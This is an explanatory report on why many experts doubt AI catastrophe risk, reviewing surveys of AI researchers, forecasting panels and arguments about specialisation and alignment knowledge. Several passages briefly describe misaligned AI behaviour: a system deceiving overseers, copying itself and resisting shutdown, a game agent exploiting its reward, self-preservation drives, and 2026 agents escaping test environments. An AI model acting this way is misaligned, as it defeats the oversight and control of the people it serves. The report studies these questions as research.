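# Why Many Experts Dismiss AI Risk, and Whether Explaining the Alignment Problem Changes Their Minds

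## What does it mean for an expert to dismiss AI risk?

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about whether it could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun is not worried "at all"; he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Those who are worried often say that the doubters have never encountered the argument for AI risk. Evidence can help test this explanation of the doubters' opinions, but only once the terms are clear.

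In this dispute, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Axios describes several ways people fear this could happen. People might use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. A system with enough autonomy might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. AI might also improve AI faster than anyone could follow. Some writers use the term more broadly. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) also counts the discrimination and harm to privacy that today's software causes. Many people who are sceptical about catastrophe take these present harms very seriously.

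An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Forecasting the second kind of outcome requires a threshold for what counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* sets it at world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not meet this extreme threshold if the survivors rebuilt. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, prefers a spectrum, since a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions might set off wars and breakdowns that led to extinction. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore give very different probabilities of existential risk because one of them counts only the most extreme outcomes.

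The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour or goals differ from what its designers intended, and this already happens in small systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) retells the case of an agent that developers trained to play a racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race. Misalignment is harmless in a game, but the fear is that a far more capable system could have the same kind of flaw. That fear rests on a claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and stay switched on.

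### Five attitudes behind one word

In 2025, the website The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). An expert who says no may have any of at least five attitudes, and different evidence would shift each of them.

Some experts think the harm is impossible, or talk as if they do. In 2023 LeCun called the idea that a superintelligent AI would escape human control "just preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends. He granted that AI would surpass human intelligence, perhaps decades later, but denied that loss of control would follow. Other sceptics hold that nobody can build a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything). Yampolskiy notes that most of them ultimately allow a very small probability rather than zero.

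Thinking the harm very unlikely is a different position, because it involves a probability that can be revised. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project ended with a median forecast of 0.12 per cent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, against 20 per cent for the concerned group. But "dismissal" is a poor word for sceptics like the one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", or the one who protested that the label "risk-concerned" fitted sceptics too.

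Other experts think the risk is real but too distant to matter now. The best-known version of this view, which Brookings credits to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, dates from 2015 and compares worrying about existential risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Brookings itself argued in July 2025 that plenty of time remained because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That premise has become harder to defend, since by September 2026 Axios was reporting "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research. Experts who are unconcerned because the risk is distant should become more concerned as it gets closer, so this attitude is unusually easy to check against later behaviour, though the timescales can be long. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median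 answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

A fourth attitude ranks other harms above AI catastrophe. Ball (2026) states this view in the title, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) also thinks extinction by 2030 is absurd, but much of his complaint is that AI is already doing harm and that talk of doom has made the AI companies richer and more powerful. This ranking is a judgement about priorities, so someone could hold it while putting the odds of catastrophe at 5 per cent, if they thought nothing useful could be done about it yet.

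Some people refuse to put a number on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe such estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar past events or, as with asteroid strikes, by using a trusted model. But extinction by AI has no precedent, and nobody has a trusted model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check a forecaster's record on an unprecedented event. The argument applies equally to forecasts of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent, although Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. Relatedly, according to Axios, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while outside it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation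 of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

People sometimes combine these attitudes in ways that look inconsistent. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 AI experts rated a list of statements. Among the experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The two shares add up to 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent of the sample must have agreed with both statements if everyone rated both. Only one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, so the shares may not hold for the profession. Still, a pollster who asked only one of these questions would have classed the people who agreed with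 both as either concerned or sceptical, depending on the question.

### Which experts

The word "expert" is nearly as loose. It can include alignment researchers, who give many of the starkest warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that human extinction within a decade was more than 10 per cent likely, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

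Other machine-learning researchers, such as LeCun, build and study learning systems but do not work on alignment. Yampolskiy, who is strongly concerned about AI risk, lists such people under the heading "Wrong Experts". He compares them to a person who knows everything about cement but not necessarily where to put the emergency exits.

Scholars in other fields address the parts of the argument that touch their subject. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, whom Nielsen cites, found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned about loss of control as early as 2014. According to Brookings, the philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks general intelligence presupposes sentience, which language models lack. Economists have asked what a single-minded machine would do to everyone else's resources.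 The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued publicly that AI may not be so dangerous, and *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) is a long and rather heated reply. Each of these people knows one or two steps of the argument well and has to take others partly on trust.

Superforecasters are people, usually generalists, with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of forecasting. Their record is the reason to listen to them, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to unprecedented events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists, referred by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community, a philanthropic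 movement that has long worried about AI. Comparing the two groups needs care because they differed in how they were recruited as well as in expertise.

The two camps also disagree about which expertise counts. Marcus, in turn, accuses the concerned camp of narrowness, and argues that people at AI labs imagine a war between humans and machines but know nothing about how war works. Ball goes further and claims that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator.

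### The explanation on trial

People concerned about AI risk often say that experts are sceptical because they are specialised, so they may be skilled at building AI without being familiar with the alignment problem, and because they don't know how poorly anyone understands current AI systems. On this account, a short walkthrough (an ordered presentation of the argument with room for objections) would change many of their minds.

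These parts usually appear separately. Yampolskiy's point about cement concerns specialisation, as does *Facing AI extinction* (2023), in which a researcher with ten years in the field writes that colleagues are often ignorant of the arguments and too quick to treat outsiders' worries as science fiction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) addresses the poor understanding of current systems, quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how surprised and alarmed outsiders are to learn that AI's makers do not understand how it works. On changing minds, Yampolskiy calls education "the only solution" and finds it hard to see how an intelligent person could study the best literature and stay unconvinced. The claim about short walkthroughs is bolder, because a walkthrough involves much less than studying a literature.

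Together the parts make up a deficit explanation, the claim that people doubt a risk mainly because they lack information about it. Sceptics have likewise attributed concern about AI to a lack of information. In 2009 a panel of AI scientists who were doubtful about any "intelligence explosion" recommended outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Yampolskiy quotes the recommendation and proposes the reverse, outreach to inform sceptics about the risk.

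If specialisation is the cause, concern should rise with closeness to alignment work. Field's survey fits this, since the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. But worried people choose to go into alignment research, and most of Field's safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the pattern would appear even if the work had never changed anyone's mind. Stronger evidence would be concern that grows after people take up the subject, or that rises with familiarity among researchers who met the arguments by accident. If researchers outside the alignment field who had read the arguments were no more worried than those who hadn't, that would count against the claim. LeCun already seems not to fit it, because he has publicly answered the argument for instrumental convergence, including its stock example of a robot that will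 let nothing stop it fetching coffee, but a single case is weak evidence.

The claim about poor understanding concerns opacity, meaning that nobody can tell how a system works internally by reading its code or the numbers set in training. If sceptics are calm because they don't know this, they should overestimate how well engineers can explain their systems, and they should worry more once they learn the truth. Sceptics who describe the opacity accurately and stay calm would be evidence against the claim. Amodei was writing about people outside the field, so the claim could hold for economists but not for machine-learning researchers, the group whose scepticism is hardest to explain. LeCun said of the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 that the enclosures were "leaky and horribly designed", which a person could say while fully aware of how little anyone understands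 the agents.

The claim about walkthroughs is the simplest to test, by asking people's opinions before and after presenting the argument. A convincing result would be a lasting shift among experts who began as sceptics, larger than the shift among people who read something unrelated. A small shift could come from politeness towards the presenter alone. The claim would fail if opinions didn't change, or if they reverted within weeks.

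It could fail alone, too. Ignorance may have caused a person's doubt years ago without an hour's talk being able to cure it now.

The alternatives to a deficit explanation attribute the disagreement to causes that information does not easily change. Nielsen traces it mainly to sincere differences in assumptions and in how far people trust reasoning from simplified models before there is direct proof. But Nielsen has also met many sceptics who never seriously tried to understand the best form of the argument, which supports the deficit explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute weighed four hypotheses: that the two groups had not engaged with or understood each other, that they disagreed about what would happen by 2030, that they disagreed about the longer run, and that their worldviews differed in ways that go beyond AI. More information could correct the first of these, but its effect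 on differences in worldview is much less clear.

Both camps forget that explaining why someone holds a view does not show the view to be false. Yampolskiy points to the salaries and stock options that depend on unobstructed AI development. LeCun speaks of "paranoia" among the worried, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself imposed. All of this could be true without making any argument about alignment stronger or weaker. Even *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that relies heavily on the alarm of eminent scientists, advises readers to evaluate the arguments. What causes people to hold a view does affect how much weight their testimony deserves. If worry led people into alignment research and not the other way round, widespread worry among alignment researchers is weak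 evidence that the worry is justified. The calm of people whose pay depends on building AI should be discounted to the same degree.

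## How many experts are sceptical, and does it depend on their field?

Most AI experts who answer surveys do not dismiss AI risk outright. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is usually between 2 and 10 per cent, and a large minority give much higher estimates. The number of sceptics depends on how low an estimate must be to count as sceptical, and on how the question is worded. The wording seems to matter more than the respondent's field, although there is little evidence on fields outside AI.

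### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most familiar figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 this team, led by the research group AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 responded, or 15 per cent of those with working addresses. Many respondents got one of three questions about extinction.

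| What probability do you put on... | Answers | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

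The median answer to the first question was 5 per cent, so about half of the people who got it said 5 per cent or less. The mean was three times as high, at 16.2 per cent, because some people gave very large answers. The lower half averaged at most 5 per cent, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27, which means respondents did not broadly agree on 5 per cent. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also reports a gap of 19 percentage points between the lower and upper quartiles, so a quarter of respondents must have said 19 per cent or more.

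At least half of the respondents gave an answer of 5 per cent or less and 47 per cent gave an answer of 10 per cent or more, which leaves at most 3 per cent in between. People evidently picked round numbers. As a result, the headline median would have doubled if another 4 per cent of respondents had said 10 instead of 5.

People asked the second question, about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI, gave higher answers on average than people asked the general one. The averages are inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to those outcomes and can't be more likely than all of them together. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance in who got which question. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

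A broader question that went to every respondent is more useful for counting sceptics. Grace and colleagues told people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 58 per cent gave the worst outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and 42 per cent gave it less. At most 36 per cent can have ruled it out completely, because 64 per cent of all respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes. Most respondents thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

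Grace and colleagues also summarised for respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". After reading it, 54 per cent called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today, which resembles the view that the risk is real but distant. On another question, 61 per cent thought it unlikely that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. So a majority accepted each of two points that, according to the deficit explanation, sceptics haven't taken in. Different subsets of respondents answered these questions, though, so the results can't show how many people who accepted both points also gave low probabilities.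 Asked about other people's worries, 55 per cent of researchers attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

These answers are three years old, and the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, uses the same responses. Up to 2023, concern did not rise as the technology seemed to get closer. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. If researchers were calm mainly because the technology seemed far off, that share should have risen. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but researchers from those two answered much like the rest in 2023, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the fall.

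### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them were asked from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. On this view, almost any set of answers could support an alarming headline.

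The disputed assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the extinction figures. None of the three extinction questions contains it. The question about five outcomes does, and its mean for the worst outcome was 9 per cent, lower than any mean in the table. However, respondents had to spread 100 points over the five outcomes, which may have lowered that mean.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. One of his objections was that the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. This is a fair criticism of the general question, but the question about loss of control, which came closest to naming a mechanism, drew the highest estimates. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders in the effective altruism movement. Katja Grace, who leads its research, replied that she had written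 one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI-caused extinction. She also argued that it is worth having at least one survey of whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern.

Dietterich also does not believe that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they give a number, and this doubt is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues concede much of it. They describe their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and report that the wording of questions had large effects on the answers. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date moved to 2116, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

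Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who saw example odds of rare events gave answers almost a million times lower than those who did not. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from this effect, but they did not repeat the experiment with their own respondents. If the effect is even a small fraction as strong among researchers, many of the answers of 5 per cent mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The preference for round numbers fits that reading. Wording that lowers every estimate would also shrink the apparent gap between a researcher who says 5 per cent and a sceptic who says 0.1 per cent.

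The 85 per cent who did not respond could also have skewed the results. In the extreme case where none of them would have said 10 per cent or more to the first question, the true share would be 7 per cent instead of 47. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a skew by comparing 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers and heavily cited authors were less common among the respondents, which supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that busy senior people would be less likely to reply. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59 per cent gave the worst outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48 per cent, among people with twenty or more years in their field. Respondents in industry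 and academia gave the same median estimate for extinction.

Most respondents don't seem to have taken part because of a preoccupation with the subject either. The invitation said only that the survey concerned the future of AI progress, and just one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A sample self-selected for interest would probably look very different. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the first question, and their median before the event was around 50 per cent. These checks don't address Mitchell's other point, that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics, where many of the people who prioritise present harms publish their work.

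### What experts have forecast since

The best source for current opinion is LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 and described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It sends its members new questions roughly once a month and is due to run until 2028. At launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Members explain their forecasts in writing. The institute can also ask the same people a question again, as it did about AI's effect on society in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, so changes in the figures can reflect changes of opinion rather than a different set of respondents.

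The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start. The panel gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

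| AI-related catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking about two scenarios helps separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. Two experts could agree on the danger of very capable AI, yet give overall figures for 2100 that are up to five times apart because one of them expects progress to stall. But expecting slow progress doesn't explain all of the low forecasts. Even when asked to assume that AI will rival the best humans by 2030, at least half of the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent or less. Some forecasters wrote that smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

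Few of these experts think AI is safe overall. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In the rapid world, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI.

LEAP's 2 to 10 per cent can't be compared with the 5 per cent of 2023 to judge whether opinion has moved, because the questions differ too much. A pandemic that killed a billion people, but from which the survivors recovered fully, would count under LEAP's question and not under the one Grace and colleagues used. A future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to machines would count only under Grace and colleagues' question.

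The definition matters even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk rated 24 kinds of harm. If companies and governments carried on as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24, and at about 17 per cent for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones.

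These numbers are far above LEAP's 1 per cent by 2030, even with rapid progress. But Saeri and colleagues count a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to institutions or rights as a catastrophe, whereas LEAP's threshold is roughly 800 million deaths. The participants also differed. Nearly all of those in the Saeri study had at least two years' professional experience working on AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and each rated only the harms they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than experts in general. The study is better evidence about which dangers specialists rank highest than about how many experts are sceptical.

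### Comparing fields

The groups within LEAP mostly gave similar forecasts in the panel's first three rounds, in 2025, though their forecasts should have differed if training in a particular field produced scepticism. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on every question about the speed of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the groups largely expect similar futures. With around 70 to 120 people in each group, it could have missed small differences, but it would probably have detected a large one between economists and computer scientists. The large differences were between individuals. When LEAP asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in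 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected 50 per cent and the least optimistic quarter expected 10 per cent.

A separate survey supports the same conclusion. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 61 per cent chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, compared with 62 per cent for the AI experts, 55 per cent for the superforecasters and 59 per cent for the public. Even "moderate" progress meant AI that could do coding tasks that take a person five days.

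The economists expected little to follow from such progress. If AI advanced rapidly enough to outperform all humans at many tasks and run companies as well as a competent chief executive, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by about 3.5 per cent a year, a rate it last sustained over a decade between 1992 and 2001. The economists cited shortages of power and chips, and the decades that industry took to make good use of electricity. An economist could therefore accept an AI researcher's forecast of what machines will be able to do and still doubt that it would transform the world. Comparing only forecasts of AI progress would miss this scepticism.

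Both comparisons also concern AI progress and its economic effects, so the finding that fields agree about the speed of AI doesn't show whether they agree about its dangers. Because LEAP's published highlights on catastrophe give one median for all experts, they don't show whether its economists are less worried about mass deaths than its computer scientists.

Older surveys reviewed by Grace and colleagues reached other groups but asked different questions. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. Of 327 respondents, 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But the respondents were only about 5 per cent of the target group, and someone can call an outcome plausible while giving it a very small probability. In 2023 the polling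 firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72 per cent were optimistic. Optimism of this kind is a poor measure of scepticism, since many of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey still gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

Only one of these studies compares AI experts with scientists from distant fields on the question of extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues asked participants how likely AI was to wipe out humanity by 2100. The median answer was 3 per cent among AI experts, 2 per cent among experts on nuclear weapons and biological threats, and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The two expert groups had only 59 members in total, and the uncertainty range for the AI experts' median was about 0.5 to 10 per cent, so the results are compatible with no difference between these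 two groups or with quite a large one.

Most of the studies sampled AI researchers or people who work on AI policy and risk, so evidence about scholars in other fields is thin. The surveys give no separate figures for physicists, biologists, mathematicians or philosophers, and those with no professional reason to study AI would rarely have been invited onto the expert panels. The economists surveyed were not typical of their field, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose people who study AI or technological change, along with some very prominent economists. The nuclear and biological experts already thought about catastrophes as part of their jobs. The belief that able people outside AI tend to dismiss the risk therefore rests mostly on individual cases such as Steven Pinker's.

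## Does specialisation explain the scepticism?

Many AI researchers know little about alignment research, and those who know least tend to worry slightly less. It is much harder to tell whether ignorance makes them less worried. The most direct evidence is one small survey, and about eight safety researchers may account for most of the pattern in it.

### How narrow expertise could produce doubt

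Yampolskiy points out that a typical AI researcher is an expert in only one branch of the field, such as computer vision or knowledge representation. This doesn't make them an expert on safety, just as writing software doesn't make someone an expert on cybersecurity. Nobody has time to investigate every claim from a distant branch, so a specialist is likely to judge such a claim by its reputation, and the claim that machines will escape human control sounds like the plot of a film. Yampolskiy thinks some sceptics have met only weak versions of the argument, found them easy to dismiss, and concluded that the rest were no better.

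This account assumes that even clever, technically trained people need to study the argument before they can judge it. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defends that assumption in general terms, without discussing AI. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack expertise. For example, Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers who tested such doses did not find the promised effects. According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and a trespasser may lack either or both.

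Experts who pass judgment outside their own field often assume that their skills will carry over, and Ballantyne cites experiments that suggest this is only sometimes true. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. When researchers told pupils that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters answered with a number.

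Computer vision is fairly close to alignment, since both involve training neural networks and use much of the same mathematics. A vision researcher who has never read about alignment therefore probably lacks evidence more than skill. This favours the deficit explanation, because evidence is easier to supply than skill. Economists and physicists work further from alignment.

Ballantyne's argument also applies to people who are worried about AI. It is mainly about "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is one, since it depends on machine learning, computer security, biology, economics and politics. An alignment researcher who gives a confident probability of extinction is trespassing on most of these fields. Ballantyne advises trespassers to become less confident, but does not tell them to adopt the views of the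 people whose field they have entered. Following this advice would make a sceptic with LeCun's "zero concerns" more worried and someone who thought catastrophe nearly certain less worried.

Trespassers can sometimes defend themselves by showing that the other field has nothing to offer. Ballantyne feels entitled to dismiss astrologers' claims because their methods can't establish them, even though astrologers know things about astrology that Ballantyne doesn't. Critics who call worries about AI "pseudoscientific" or "crypto-religious", two of the insults Yampolskiy collects, are in effect using this defence. It works only if they have good grounds for their low opinion of the field. Ballantyne warns that outsiders find it easier to call a field worthless than to tell whether it is, and has often heard philosophers from other specialisms call a famous problem in epistemology "a complete waste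 of time".

### Does working close to AI make people calmer?

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with distance from the people who produce the knowledge about it. Producers are fairly uncertain because they know how many judgement calls went into their results. Uncertainty is lowest one step away, among people who use the technology and are committed to it, and this dip is the trough. It rises again further out, among the technology's opponents and supporters of rival technologies. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and ignorant outsiders fear it.

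Nuclear weapons designers work in a well-established technical field, yet in interviews described in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they stressed that knowing how the weapons behave depends on human judgement and not just on hard facts or firm deductions from theory. MacKenzie adds that they may have had particular reasons for saying so.

If AI followed this pattern, the calmest people would be those who build products on top of finished models, and those who train the models would be less sure. The evidence for this is slight. The industry respondents in Field's survey were slightly more likely than the academics to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but there were only about 14 of them. In the much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, industry and academic respondents gave the same median estimate for extinction. The trough also describes confidence that a technology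 works as claimed, and someone could doubt that an AI system works well without thinking it dangerous.

Lahsen interviewed climate modellers, observed them at work, and found the trough too simple even for climate models. The models' producers were hard to separate from their users, and the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the models' shortcomings. The same difficulties arise in AI, where someone who downloads a model and trains it further is both a user and a producer. Working closely with AI could make a researcher either more aware of its flaws or less aware of them, so the trough is a poor guide to which camp is right.

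### What AI experts know about alignment

The most direct evidence comes from Field, who asked AI experts what they knew about alignment research and what they believed about the risk. Field mostly contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 people who responded rated their familiarity with four ideas from standard machine learning and four from alignment research. The alignment ideas included the alignment problem, instrumental convergence and scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI systems that have become more capable than people. The most obscure was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

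| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew a little | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The middle column is 100 minus the sum of the other two. For instrumental convergence, 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, 16 per cent knew a little about it, and an unknown number of the remaining 63 per cent had heard the term. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who "had heard of" it, which will mislead anyone who reads only the abstract.

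Even with the correct figures, most of these experts knew next to nothing about instrumental convergence, which is central to the case for worrying about AI. But at most a third knew as little about the alignment problem itself, while 43 per cent thought that people overstate catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a tenth of the sample knew something about the alignment problem and still thought the risks were overstated.

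Specialists don't know all of machine learning either. Some 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn from data. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. In the sample, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but only 37 per cent knew even a little about it under that name.

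Field also found that certain beliefs tended to go together. In the view Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. People who held these beliefs tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about alignment. In the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will develop drives of their own and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field identified these views from correlations between answers, not from two separate camps of people, and the average answers on whether AIs will be mere tools and whether people overstate the risks were both close to neutral.

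Experts who knew more about alignment concepts tended to be less sceptical. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Of those who knew more about instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought that AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of those who knew less. They were also less likely to say the risks are overstated. Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with its premises.

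### Does the ignorance cause the doubt?

The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squaring that number shows that about 5 per cent of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other. Field concludes that unfamiliarity is "strongly correlated" with lower concern, which overstates the relationship. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

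A few safety researchers may account for much of even this weak relationship. They made up 9 per cent of the people who gave an occupation, which was probably eight people, since Field's occupation percentages fit a total of about 86. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship at which Field ran the survey. They disagreed strongly that people overstate the risks, with an average answer of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence near the top of the scale, as seems likely, the difference between these eight and everyone else would be enough to produce a correlation close to −0.2. Familiarity could then have made almost no difference among ordinary machine-learning researchers, the people whose scepticism needs explaining.

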